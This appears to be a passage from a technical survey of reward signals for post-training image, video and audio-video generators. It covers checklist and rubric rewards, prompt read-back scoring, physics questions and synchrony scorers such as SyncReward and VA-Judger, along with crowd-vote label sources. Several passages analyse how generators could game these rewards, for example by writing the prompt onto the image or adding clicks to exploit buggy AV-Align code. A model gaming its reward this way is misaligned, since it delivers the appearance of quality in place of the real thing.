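Rewarding faithfulness alone can make images worse. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* reports that after FLUX.2 was trained on only the checklist reward, AI judges preferred its images to the original model's just 37% of the time. The new images had less detail and sometimes ignored the requested style. The checklist questions also cover only what the prompt requests, so adding an unrequested object does not lower the reward.

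### Learning general rules from preferences

A rubric can also consist of general rules that apply to every prompt. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, developed a way to learn such rules from only 256 preference pairs:

1. Gemini 3 Flash looks at each pair, explains why people preferred one image, and turns the explanation into a general rule.
2. An AI judge checks every image against every rule. The score s for a rule is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes".
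3. A statistical model finds the weights for the rules that best predict people's choices, and drops rules that add little.
4. Gemini examines pairs that the weighted rules still get wrong and proposes new rules. The process then repeats from step 2.

The statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that people can read:

P(A beats B) = σ( w₁(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + … + w_N(s_N(A) − s_N(B)) )

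Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the weights of redundant rules to exactly zero. Kao and colleagues keep only positive weights, so obeying a rule cannot lower the score.

They tested the rules on the image part of MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences. Using the rules, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general model, agreed with people 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, which was trained on over a million pairs. When Qwen scored each image separately without the rules, it was right only 26.5% of the time, mostly because it gave many pairs equal scores. Counting each tie as half right raises that figure to 58.0%, so the rules added about 4.5 points. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the rules did little better than asking it to compare the two images directly (71.4% against 70.8%).

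The rules were more useful for training. On TIIF, a test of how well images follow instructions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on short prompts rose from 65.3 to 71.6 when Kao and colleagues trained it with the rules, and to 68.8 when they used HPSv3. In a human study, 30 people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the rule-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Kao and colleagues report a margin of error of about 4 points, but that seems to treat every vote as independent. With only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

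### Checking objects and text by program

Some requirements can be checked without a general AI judge. GenEval, the test of counts, colours and positions from the first section, uses an object detector, a network that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A program can count the boxes labelled "dog", or compare the positions of two boxes to check that the dog is to the left of the sledge. This is fast and gives the same answer every time. But a detector may miss a dog that stands partly behind another, and the boxes don't show whether the dogs are pulling the sledge or running beside it.

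*SpatialReward* (2026) is a reward for detailed spatial relations, which it judged better than existing reward models did in the paper's tests. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) replaces learned scorers with exact programs that check the pixels of generated images. It derives its prompts and constraints from computer-generated scenes. Any image that satisfies the constraints passes, so the method needs no reference picture. However, it works only for requirements that a program can test in this way.

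For writing inside images, optical character recognition (OCR) converts the picture of the text back into characters, and a program compares them with the requested words. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* added such a reward for Ideogram 4 because other post-training had damaged the generator's ability to write. A general AI model transcribes all the text in the image without seeing the prompt. This should stop it from reading the expected words into garbled letters. Each requested phrase then gets a score:

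text score = 0.5 × exact match + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × share of words found

Suppose a sign should read "NORTH GATE" but reads "NORTH GTE". The text is not an exact match, its similarity to the requested text might be 0.9, and one of the two words is correct. The score is 0 + 0.27 + 0.1 = 0.37, which is more than a blank sign would get. However, the formula checks only for the requested phrases, so a correct sign surrounded by gibberish would still get the full score.

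### Reading the prompt back from the image

Instead of asking questions, a judge can measure how easy it would be to guess the prompt from the picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, call this reward SpectraReward. A general model that reads images and text receives the generated image and then the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The reward is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

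R = (1/L) × [log p(x₁ | image) + log p(x₂ | image, x₁) + … + log p(x_L | image, x₁, …, x_{L−1})]

Here x₁ to x_L are the scored tokens of the prompt. If the prompt asks for two cats and the picture shows five, the word "two" becomes much less likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with test images, in which the probability dropped mainly for the words naming the number or object that the image got wrong.

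Some words are easy to guess without the image. For example, almost any language model predicts "Tower" after "the Eiffel". This predictability does not distort GRPO, because the part of the reward that depends only on the text is the same for every image in a group and cancels out.

A single error is harder to detect when the prompt is long. If the probability of one word falls from 0.4 to 0.02, its logarithm falls by 3. This lowers the reward by 0.3 for a prompt of 10 tokens, but by only 0.03 for one of 100. Random variation in the other 99 tokens can easily hide a change this small. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried adjusting the scores of individual tokens to address this, but found no consistent benefit.

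The researchers trained BAGEL, an open model that both reads and generates images, with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge. BAGEL's score rose from 84.0 to 88.3 on GenEval and from 75.2 to 85.2 on TIIF's short prompts. The best earlier method in the comparison, which uses separate questions, scored 85.0 and 78.9, but it also used a different training algorithm. When the researchers paired the question-based reward with their own algorithm, it reached 88.0 and 83.3, so most of the apparent advantage of reading the prompt back came from the algorithm. Reading the prompt back is still attractive because it needs no question writing and only one pass through the judge.

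How the judge produces its score matters more. In another comparison, Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried three rewards, apparently with BAGEL's own image-reading ability as the judge. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 lowered the GenEval score from 84.0 to 77.7. Using the probability of "yes" to a question about the whole prompt gave 83.1, and reading the prompt back gave 89.5. A larger judge did not always help. The GenEval score was 86.8 with Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge and 87.8 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

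A generator could in principle exploit this reward by writing the prompt on the picture, which would make every word easy to guess. Huang, Zhang and colleagues' results on several other tests suggest that BAGEL did not do this, but the risk might grow with longer training.

### What if the answer isn't in the prompt?

All these rewards check a picture against a text. They can catch a factual error only if the text mentions the fact or the judge learned it in training. Ban and colleagues split prompts into questions, and their instructions forbid asking about anything the prompt doesn't mention or imply. For "a French soldier at Waterloo", the questions would probably cover a soldier and a battlefield, but not the cut of his coat.

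Written claims are easier to check than pictures. If a chatbot states the year of a battle, someone can look it up in a reliable source. To check a uniform in a picture, the judge must first notice the collar, describe it correctly, and then find out what it should look like. The judge can go wrong at any of these steps, and the answer may exist only in old paintings or museum collections. Many written claims are also hard to verify, but checking a picture adds the step of turning what it shows into a claim.

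A judge model's own knowledge is an unreliable way to check accuracy. MMRB2 includes preference pairs based on WISE, a test whose prompts require cultural or scientific knowledge. In Kao and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on only 50.9% of these pairs, about the same as guessing, compared with 59.4% across the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 65.0%, compared with 70.8% overall. WISE pairs were the hardest of the five groups for both models. The labels are also people's preferences, and those people may not have known the facts either.

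Judges also have trouble with physics. On ViVerBench, a test of how well models check images, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B was right about 60% of the time in the two physics categories. They then trained it to split prompts into questions and score each part. Its overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.4%, but its accuracy in the physics categories fell slightly, to 57.3% and 58.2%. The training evidently improved how the model checks images without teaching it the physics it lacked.

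The same seems to be true of generators. Training BAGEL to make its prompts easier to read back left its WISE score unchanged at 0.53 out of 1. When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, the same training raised its score from 0.70 to 0.74. The written reasoning can supply the fact a prompt depends on, so that the model only has to draw it faithfully. For "the metal that is liquid at room temperature", for example, the model can write "mercury" before it draws. The reward therefore seems to have improved BAGEL's drawing more than its knowledge.

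Image generators' current scores depend heavily on the test. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, two open generators that don't produce written reasoning, scored 0.4 and 0.5 on WISE. The slightly newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 87% on the world-knowledge part of another test, UniGenBench++. When Kao and colleagues trained it with each of six rewards, its score on short prompts ended up between 88% and 90%. That test leaves little room to show whether a reward improves factual accuracy.

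Developers can also avoid the problem by removing prompts that depend on obscure people, places or things before training, as *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* did. Stricter filtering gave slightly better results overall, but it also removed many of the cases in which the generator could have learned facts.

A more promising approach is to give the judge a correct example. A maze or a Sudoku grid has a known solution, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues show the judge a picture of the solution next to the generator's attempt. They report that the judge is more accurate with the solution than without it. This is harder for a street scene with a clock, because thousands of different pictures would be correct. The judge would have to compare the position of the hands and ignore everything else.

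### Training a video generator on physics questions

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) applies the idea of a reference to video. It starts with about 5,000 real clips and their captions, and trains a generator as follows:

1. A language model splits each caption into its main elements and writes yes/no questions about the match with the caption, physical plausibility and visual quality.
2. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prepares the target answers. For physics and visual quality, it bases them on the real clip. Each answer consists of "yes" and a short explanation, and the researchers drop any clip for which the judge answers no.
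3. The generator makes its own video from the caption. The judge receives this video and the question, along with the real clip if the question concerns physics or visual quality.
4. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to each word of the target answer. It is low if the generated video makes the target answer likely.
5. The gradient of this loss passes back through the judge and the decoder to the last few denoising steps. Only the generator changes.

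This is a reward-gradient method, like DRaFT. The explanations help because they contain more detail than a "yes". The generator scored 55.38 on VBench-2.0, a test of video generators, when trained with explanations, and 53.30 with yes/no answers alone. It scored 52.47 when the researchers attached explanations to the wrong questions.

VBench-2.0 combines general AI judges with specialised measures, which its developers calibrated against human labels. The table shows its scores for versions of the generator Wan2.1-1.3B trained on the same data with different methods.

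| Training | Overall | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.99 | 48.40 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 51.13 |
| Flow-GRPO | 50.64 | 54.37 |
| VideoReward | 53.55 | 54.26 |
| One question: "Does this video match the prompt?" | 53.70 | 55.61 |
| Diffusion-DRF | 55.38 | 56.85 |

Diffusion-DRF had the highest physics score, but its physics questions can explain only a small part of the gain. Every other method also raised the physics score without using physics questions, and training with the single general question came within 1.3 points of the full method. Training on physics questions alone lowered the overall score to 51.81. They did help when combined with the other questions, since leaving them out reduced the overall score from 55.38 to 53.92.

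Without the real clips, or with clips that didn't match the captions, the overall score differed from the original generator's by no more than normal variation. The method is therefore limited to events for which developers have suitable footage. The judge also receives only 10 of a video's 49 frames, so it could miss a ball that briefly passes through a wall. The generator still collapsed after about 3,000 training steps.

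People compared the trained generator with the original on 200 prompts. They preferred the trained version 29% of the time and the original 17%, and had no preference 54% of the time. But they judged how well the videos matched the prompts, so the only evidence that the physics improved comes from automatic scores.

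## How can a reward measure whether sound and picture match in time?

In a well-synchronised clip, a speaker's lips open just as the b in "ball" sounds, and a hammer's bang comes just as it strikes. A scorer can compare sound and picture at many points during speech, because the lips keep moving, but at only one instant for a hammer blow.

Sound can also fail to match the picture in meaning, as when the hammer blow sounds like a doorbell. *Diverse and Aligned Audio-to-Video Generation via Text-to-Video Model Adaptation* (Yariv, Gat and colleagues, 2023) calls agreement in meaning semantic alignment and agreement in time temporal alignment. The two need separate measures, because a doorbell can ring exactly when the hammer lands, and a realistic bang can come half a second late.

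### How large an error do people notice?

The International Telecommunication Union's broadcasting standard, *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), draws on viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. The table converts its average thresholds to frames at 24 per second, each lasting 41.7 milliseconds.

| | Sound too early | Sound too late |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers start to notice | 45 ms (1.1 frames) | 125 ms (3.0 frames) |
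| Viewers find it unacceptable | 90 ms (2.2 frames) | 185 ms (4.4 frames) |

People tolerate late sound better than early sound, perhaps because they are used to hearing things after they see them. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, so someone 40 metres from a hammer blow hears it about 120 milliseconds after seeing it.

ITU's listed test material is a newsreader whose lips are easy to see. A hammer blow may need tighter timing, since the contact and the bang are sudden, but the standard has no figures for such sounds. TV Technology's *ATSC Recommends AV Sync Rules* reports that ATSC, the US digital television standards body, found the ITU limits inadequate. ATSC's own limits allow sound to be up to 15 milliseconds early or 45 milliseconds late, but they apply only to the first half of the broadcasting chain. Errors add up along the chain, so each part is allowed only a share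 of the total error that viewers will accept.

A good synchrony reward should therefore respond to errors of about one to three frames.

### SyncNet and AV-Align

Chung and Zisserman introduced SyncNet, the best-known measure of lip sync, in *Out of time* (2016). One network converts a short stretch of mouth images into a vector, and a second does the same for the sound. They trained both on unlabelled video so that mouth movements and the speech that goes with them produce similar vectors. To measure a timing error, a program shifts the sound relative to the picture and finds the offset at which the vectors are closest.

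SyncNet gives this offset in whole frames, as *On the Audio-visual Synchronization for Lip-to-Speech Synthesis* (2023) points out. At 25 frames per second, each frame lasts 40 milliseconds, which is roughly precise enough for speech by the ITU thresholds. SyncNet needs a visible face, so it can't measure the offset for other sounds, such as a hammer blow.

SyncNet also assumes that the whole soundtrack is early or late by the same amount. *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020) used it to evaluate generated lip movements, and many later projects did the same. But Nayak, Schuler and colleagues note in *A Deep Dive Into Neural Synchrony Evaluation for Audio-visual Translation* (2022) that SyncNet was designed to correct constant shifts, whereas these projects need to detect jitter, or local mismatches. If the lips move too early for one word and too late for the next, no single offset describes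 the error.

AV-Align, from Yariv and colleagues, works for any sound with a sudden start:

1. Find the onsets in the audio, the moments when the sound suddenly gets stronger.
2. Measure how much the picture moves at each frame, averaged over the whole frame, and find the sudden peaks.
3. Count an onset or a peak as matched if the other track has one within a window of three frames.

AV-Align = (matched onsets + matched peaks) / (2 × number of distinct events)

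Suppose a video shows four hammer blows and its soundtrack has four bangs, but only three of the bangs coincide with a blow. There are five distinct events (three matched pairs, one silent blow and one stray bang), and three of them are matches, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

*A Simple but Strong Baseline for Sounding Video Generation* (2024) describes an error in the official code, which counts only the matched onsets, c, and calculates c / (onsets + peaks − c). Several onsets can match the same motion peak, because audio has a much finer time resolution than video. If three onsets fall close to a single peak, the score is 3 / (3 + 1 − 3) = 3, although the maximum should be 1. The correction uses the share of onsets that are matched, p, and the share of peaks that are matched, r:

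AV-Align = pr / (p + r − pr)

This gives 1 for the same clip. With the faulty version, a generator could earn extra reward by adding clicks around every movement.

The correction does not solve the more basic problem that large movements are a poor guide to where sounds come from. A camera cut changes every pixel and may be silent, while a speaking mouth changes only a few.

### Free labels from real clips

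Developers can train a synchrony scorer on real video without labeling it by hand. For example, they can take a clip of a tennis match, delay the sound by 0.6 seconds, and train a network to predict the delay. They already know the correct answer because they chose the delay.

In *Synchformer*, Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2024) used this method on about 1.6 million YouTube clips. They first trained two networks to give similar features to the picture and sound from the same moment of a clip. They then trained a third, smaller network to predict the offset from the whole clip's features, using 21 possible values from −2 to +2 seconds in 0.2-second steps. Researchers commonly report DeSync, the average size of the predicted offset regardless of direction. It is apparently measured in seconds, and lower is better.

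Synchformer detects shifts very well in videos of talks. A version trained on such videos chose the exact offset for 86.5% of test clips and came within one step for 99.6%. Other sounds are harder, partly because they can be brief. *Sparse in Space and Time* (2022), which introduced an earlier model of this kind, gives the example of a lion that roars only once in a clip. The source of a sound can also be very small, such as a tennis ball in the distance. Synchformer chose the exact offset for 46.8% of clips with such brief sounds and came within one step for 67.1%.

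The steps are also too coarse to capture timing errors that viewers notice. Sound that is 90 milliseconds early is at the ITU's limit of acceptability, but the nearest offset Synchformer can output is zero. The more lenient test counts an answer as correct even if it is off by one step, which is 200 milliseconds and exceeds all four thresholds in the table.

The free labels have two further problems. A network may learn to infer the shift from the file instead of the events, since *Sparse in Space and Time* showed that a model can detect traces of some common compression formats during training. The method also assumes that the original clip is in sync, but many real clips have background music or narration that matches nothing on screen. Iashin and colleagues trained a version of Synchformer to estimate whether a clip can be synchronised, and the predicted offsets were more accurate when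 they kept only the clips with high-confidence estimates. DeSync has no such filter, so a few arbitrary predictions can dominate it. For example, if the predicted offset is zero for four clips, a fifth with an offset of two seconds raises the average to 0.4 seconds.

The largest limitation is that a shift moves every sound by the same amount. Suppose a generated video shows a hammer striking at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, but has bangs only at 1 and 2.3 seconds. One bang is on time, one is late and one is missing. Shifting a real clip's sound can't produce this pattern, so Synchformer never trained on anything like it. Guan and colleagues list missing and invented sounds among the typical faults of generated clips, and describe speakers whose voices continue while their mouths stay still.

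### Does ImageBind measure timing?

ImageBind, a network from Meta, can compare pictures, sound and text with one another, while CLIP compares only pictures with text and CLAP only sound with text. Its similarity score for a picture and a sound is high when both show the same kind of thing, such as a dog and a bark, so it mainly measures meaning. *JavisDiT++* classifies both this score and a version averaged over frames (AVHScore) as measures of semantic consistency.

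JavisScore is meant to account for timing. It divides the clip into short overlapping windows, compares the sound in each window with frames from the same window, and averages the results. This should penalise a bark that comes before the dog appears. But if the dog is on screen throughout, delaying the bark by a fifth of a second will barely change the score.

### SyncReward: learning from ratings of generated clips

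Generated clips can fail in ways that shifted real clips do not, so Guan and colleagues collected human ratings of 80,000 generated clips. About 10,000 came from each of eight generators, including Veo 3, Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and LTX-2.3. The clips cover four types of sound: speech, "onset" sounds such as footsteps and impacts, musical instruments, and ambient sounds such as rain and traffic. A language model rewrote the prompts to give every sound a visible source and to remove background music.

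The scorer, SyncReward, has 1.6 billion parameters. It divides a clip of 4.75 seconds into 18 overlapping half-second segments. The first training stage uses real clips only. Two encoders convert the picture and sound of each segment into vectors, and the loss for a picture segment v is:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(v, a)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(v, a′)/τ) ]

Here a is the sound from the same moment, the sum runs over all the sound segments in the batch, sim measures similarity, and τ is a learned constant. The loss falls when v is closer to its own sound than to any other. Some of the other sounds come from different clips, which teaches the encoders about meaning. The rest come from other moments in the same clip. A drummer, for example, looks and sounds much the same throughout a clip, so the encoders have to learn timing to tell these segments apart.

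The second stage keeps the encoders fixed and uses the human ratings, which run from 0 to 2, to train a small network that combines the encoders' vectors into one score in the same range. The loss combines a penalty for distance from the human rating with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of clips whose ratings differ by at least 0.75.

Guan and colleagues tested the scorer on 1,000 other clips from the same generators, each clip with three ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations between the scorer's scores and the average ratings, multiplied by 100. A value of 100 would mean that the scorer and people ranked the clips in the same order.

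| Scorer | Speech | Onset | Instruments | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Align | 4.4 | 7.0 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| Synchformer | 32.9 | 47.3 | 32.0 | 56.5 |
| Earlier model from *Sparse in Space and Time* | 47.2 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni, not trained on the ratings | 36.3 | 26.8 | 23.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni, trained on the ratings | 69.5 | 68.6 | 64.7 | 77.2 |
| SyncReward | 79.7 | 70.5 | 68.1 | 82.1 |

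Synchformer's result for speech is surprising, because a version of it detected shifts in real talks almost perfectly. Some of the gap may come from using a version trained on other videos, but the gap also suggests that detecting a constant shift is a different task from judging generated speech.

Most of SyncReward's advantage comes from the ratings. Training on them almost doubled Qwen3-Omni's correlation for speech. SyncReward's design added another 10 points for speech, but only 2 to 5 points for the other types of sound. The free labels were important too. Over all the test clips, SyncReward's correlation was 78.2 with both stages, 60.5 with only the first and 40.9 with only the second. Removing the comparisons within a clip lowered it to 70.6.

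Any two annotators gave the same clip identical ratings only 52–55% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.23, although they rarely disagreed by the full two points. The correlation between two annotators was 45 to 50. If their errors are independent, even a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only about 85 with the average of three ratings, so SyncReward's 78.2 is close to the limit.

However, the test is easier than the scorer's job in post-training. It compares clips from different prompts and generators, so a scorer can improve its result by detecting which generator is better. The test also doesn't show whether SyncReward detects errors of one to three frames. Annotators used only three levels, and SyncReward averages the features within each half-second segment, which may blur small delays.

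### SyncReward in use

Guan and colleagues then used several synchrony measures as rewards for LTX-2.3, an open generator of video with sound. In one experiment they used best-of-N, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 clips for each prompt. In the other they trained the generator on 1,000 prompts with DiffusionNFT, using groups of 32 clips. Each training run took 100 to 162 hours on 16 H20 chips.

People compared the resulting clips on synchrony alone. In the table, SynthSync is an AI judge trained on human preferences between generated soundtracks for real videos. Higher preference scores are better.

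| Reward | Best of 16: preference | Best of 16: DeSync | Training: preference | Training: DeSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LTX-2.3) | 32.3 | 0.327 | 32.3 | 0.327 |
| AV-Align | 36.2 | 0.300 | 40.7 | 0.380 |
| Synchformer | 38.9 | 0.125 | 45.0 | 0.185 |
| SynthSync | 52.6 | 0.267 | 53.7 | 0.417 |
| SyncReward | 63.7 | 0.205 | 65.8 | 0.187 |

Guan and colleagues call the preference scores provisional. They estimated the scores from comparisons with the original generator, and plan to compare every pair of versions instead. SyncReward's lead over the original is large, but the order of the other rewards is less certain.

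SynthSync came second as a reward, even though its correlation with people's ratings on the 1,000 test clips was only 3 to 22, well below Synchformer's. Either the provisional scores are unreliable, or a scorer can be poor at comparing clips from different prompts and still choose well among clips from the same prompt.

Choosing the clips with the lowest predicted offset cut DeSync by more than half but raised the preference score by less than 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Guan and colleagues used to judge synchrony, scored these clips lower than the original ones (41.2 against 48.0).

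Training on synchrony alone can also damage other qualities. In one example of a singer, SyncReward's score rose from 0.62 to 1.63, but the instrument requested in the prompt disappeared. A reward that measures only synchrony does not penalize this omission, because a missing instrument makes no sound that could be out of time.

### Combining separate scorers

Developers can add a synchrony measure to other rewards. *JavisDiT++* did this with AV-DPO, a version of DPO for video with sound. The researchers generated three clips for each of 30,000 prompts and added the real clip that the prompt described. They scored every clip on three dimensions:

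- Audio: Audiobox Aesthetics, and ImageBind's match between sound and prompt.
- Video: VideoReward's scores for picture and motion, and ImageBind's match between video and prompt.
- Match between sound and picture: ImageBind for meaning and Synchformer for timing.

Two clips formed a pair only if one beat the other on all three dimensions. The loss shows why:

loss = −log σ(βᵥ·gᵥ + βₐ·gₐ)

Here gᵥ and gₐ are the improvements in video and sound denoising that Diffusion-DPO rewards, and the two β values set the strength of each part. If the winner had better video but worse sound, the same loss would train the generator to make worse sound.

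Choosing pairs in this way lowered DeSync from 0.807 to 0.776. Averaging all the scores into one ranking did not improve DeSync (0.810). Without the real clips, DeSync rose to 0.833, so the gain apparently depended on them. They supplied about 70% of the winners. In a small study with 100 prompts, people favoured over 25% more videos from the trained version, a clearer gain than on the automatic measures.

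Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OmniNFT*, combined similar scorers with reinforcement learning. They trained LTX-2, an earlier version of LTX-2.3, which has one branch for video and one for audio. DeSync was the reward for synchrony. When they scored 1,400 generated clips, about half had better-than-average video with worse-than-average audio, or the reverse. One clip had an advantage of −0.4 for video and +0.3 for audio. The total is −0.1, so a single reward would slightly discourage both, including the good audio. OmniNFT sends each advantage to the branch it concerns:

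video branch: A(video) + A(synchrony)
audio branch: A(audio) + A(synchrony)

Both branches receive the synchrony advantage, because either can correct the timing. The method also limits how far errors in the video can change the early layers of the audio branch. It gives more weight to the parts of the picture that make sound, such as a speaker's mouth. It finds these parts using the generator's links between picture and sound.

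LTX-2 started with a DeSync of 0.569. Training with one total advantage lowered it to 0.412, separate advantages lowered it to 0.322, and the full method reached 0.269. Since DeSync was part of the reward, some of this improvement may be specific to that measure. JavisScore, which was not a reward, rose only from 0.192 to 0.220. Zhang and colleagues report no human judgments of the clips.

### VA-Judger: one judgment of the whole clip

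Huang and colleagues argued that people's preferences for video with sound can't be divided into separate judgments, and trained a single model, VA-Judger, to compare whole clips. The model receives a prompt and two clips. It scores each clip from 1 to 10 on match to the prompt, consistency of sound and picture, audio quality, video quality and completeness, and gives a short reason for each score. The clip with the higher total wins.

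The researchers started from Qwen3-Omni, the 30-billion-parameter model that also appears in the SyncReward tests, and trained it in three stages:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared 4,390 pairs with clear differences in quality, and the model learned to reproduce its answers. This taught it the format.
2. Gemini wrote comparisons of 9,146 harder pairs, each with two clips from one generator. The researchers kept the 4,436 whose verdict and scores agreed with the human annotators' choices and the qualities they had ticked.
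3. The model practised on the harder pairs with GRPO. Half of the reward depended on choosing the right clip. The other half was the share of ticked qualities on which the preferred clip had the higher score.

If a person chose clip 2 for its timing and audio, and the model also chose clip 2 but scored it higher only for audio, the reward is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. The model therefore gets a lower reward when it guesses the right clip for the wrong reasons.

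The table shows the percentage of 1,150 new pairs on which VA-Judger and other measures agreed with people's overall preference. "Same generator" means both clips came from one generator, and "unseen" means commercial generators not in the training data.

| Measure | Easy pairs | Same generator | Unseen generators | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyncNet offset | 65.3 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 51.4 |
| DeSync | 66.3 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 56.3 |
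| ImageBind, sound and picture | 61.3 | 58.8 | 55.2 | 58.1 |
| CLAP, sound and prompt | 51.3 | 52.0 | 66.2 | 57.9 |
| Seven measures combined | 67.0 | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni before this training | 63.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| VA-Judger | 76.3 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

VA-Judger was almost 10 points better than the best combination of measures, but its lead is much less secure on unseen generators, where CLAP alone did slightly better. With 500 pairs, that difference could be chance, and CLAP was close to guessing on the other two sets, so CLAP is not a better judge in general.

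People chose the clip they liked better overall, so the low figures for SyncNet and DeSync don't prove that either measures timing badly. Two clips from one generator may have similar timing and differ mainly in other ways.

Huang and colleagues then trained LTX-2 with OmniNFT's method, using VA-Judger in place of its separate scorers. LTX-2 made eight clips for each prompt, and VA-Judger compared all 28 possible pairs. The audio quality score went to the audio branch, the video quality score went to the video branch, and the average of the other three scores went to both. Twenty people chose the best of three clips for each of 200 prompts. They chose the VA-Judger version 62.3% of the time, the OmniNFT version 27.6% and the original LTX-2 10.1%.

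### Did the generator's timing get worse?

The VA-Judger version came first on 17 of 20 automatic measures, but its DeSync was 0.592, worse than the original generator's 0.430. OmniNFT reached 0.226. Huang and colleagues attribute OmniNFT's low value to training it directly on DeSync, and say the value is consistent with reward hacking. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why their own generator did worse than the original, which wasn't trained on DeSync.

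DeSync may be at fault. It is computed by Synchformer, whose timing estimates for generated clips agree only moderately with people's judgments, and a few clips with no clear event can raise the average DeSync a great deal. Two other measures of synchrony improved, AV-Align from 0.192 to 0.228 and JavisScore from 0.074 to 0.230. These are weak evidence, though, because AV-Align hardly correlates with people's ratings and JavisScore depends mostly on whether sound and picture match in meaning.

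The problem may also lie in the generator. Only one of VA-Judger's five scores concerns how sound and picture fit together, and it covers meaning as well as timing, so a clip with worse timing can still win if its sound and motion are better. DeSync improved to 0.335 when the researchers kept the same questions and settings but used Qwen3-Omni as the judge, without training it on overall preferences. That training may therefore have shifted the reward away from timing.

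Experiments by Guan and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether DeSync reflects better timing. Training on SyncReward, which learned from human ratings of synchrony, lowered DeSync from 0.327 to 0.187, so better timing can lower DeSync. But training on SynthSync raised DeSync to 0.417, even though people still preferred the synchrony of the new clips, according to the provisional scores.

VA-Judger most likely improved other aspects of the clips but did little for their timing, or made it somewhat worse. Because people judged the clips overall, their preference doesn't show whether the timing got better. Asking them to rate only the synchrony of the same clips would test this.

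### A synchrony score or an overall judgment?

Developers want clips that people prefer, and an overall judgment comes closer to measuring that. It can penalise a singer whose instrument has vanished, or a well-timed sound that makes no sense in the scene. But it gives a weak signal about timing, because a three-frame delay is only one of the differences between two clips that can affect the result. It also takes more computation, since VA-Judger needs 28 written comparisons for a group of eight clips, while SyncReward needs eight scores.

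A dedicated synchrony score is more useful when timing is the known weakness, as in dubbing or close-ups of speech. Of the scorers here, SyncReward has the best evidence that it measures what people mean by synchrony. DeSync and AV-Align are useful for spotting large errors, but the evidence for training on them is much weaker.

The human evaluations of SyncReward and VA-Judger don't show which is better, because the researchers trained different versions of LTX and asked people different questions. The two rewards could also work together. OmniNFT already has a separate slot for a synchrony reward, so developers could use SyncReward there and an overall judge for the rest.

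## Which sources of labels can grow without more paid annotators?

Developers can get labels from users' choices, AI judges, deliberate damage to good outputs, and real recordings. All of these can grow well beyond what paid annotation allows, but they are suited to judging different qualities. Of the four, only users' choices directly record people's taste. Deliberate damage gives very reliable labels, though only for faults that a program can create.

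### Users' picks and votes

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, makes four images for each prompt, and users pick the ones they want to enlarge. Many do this in public channels on the chat service Discord. Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 of these images for HPDv3 and used the picks as labels in place of paid judgments. If every prompt came with all four images, the collection contains about 83,000 picks, each of which gives up to three pairs of a picked and an unpicked image. *Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes a much larger collection of over 20 million Midjourney samples from Discord.

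However, a single pick is weak evidence of quality. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), a classifier distinguished the images users enlarged from the rest with 55.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that saw only the prompts did slightly better, at 58.2%. Users may enlarge an image because it suits a particular project, or skip four good ones because they want to change the prompt. A newer network, or one that compared the four images directly, might predict the picks more accurately.

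Votes on Arena are more deliberate. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' rising standards, describes voting on the text version of the site. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. Rising standards should distort these comparisons less than ratings, because the same voter judges both answers on the same day.

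The votes are free, but the site has to supply two outputs for each one. Paying people might cost less than expected. At 15 seconds per vote and $10 an hour, 5 million votes would cost about $210,000, with only one judge per pair.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* tested how much a large number of votes helps. The researchers, most of whom work for Arena, removed careless voters and poor prompts, which left about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. They trained a reward model in a single pass through the votes, saving copies along the way. They then trained FLUX.2 against each copy, together with checklist rewards, and an AI judge compared the results with the original FLUX.2 on 1,000 prompts. The number of updates in the table is calculated from the batch size of about 1,000 votes.

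| Votes behind the reward model | Updates to the reward model | Generator's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | About 100 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | About 480 | 0.611 |
| 5.6 million | About 5,400 | 0.642 |

More votes helped, but with diminishing returns. The first tenfold increase raised the win rate by 7 points, and the next 56-fold increase raised it by only 3.5. The second gain could be partly luck, because each win rate, measured on 1,000 prompts, has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

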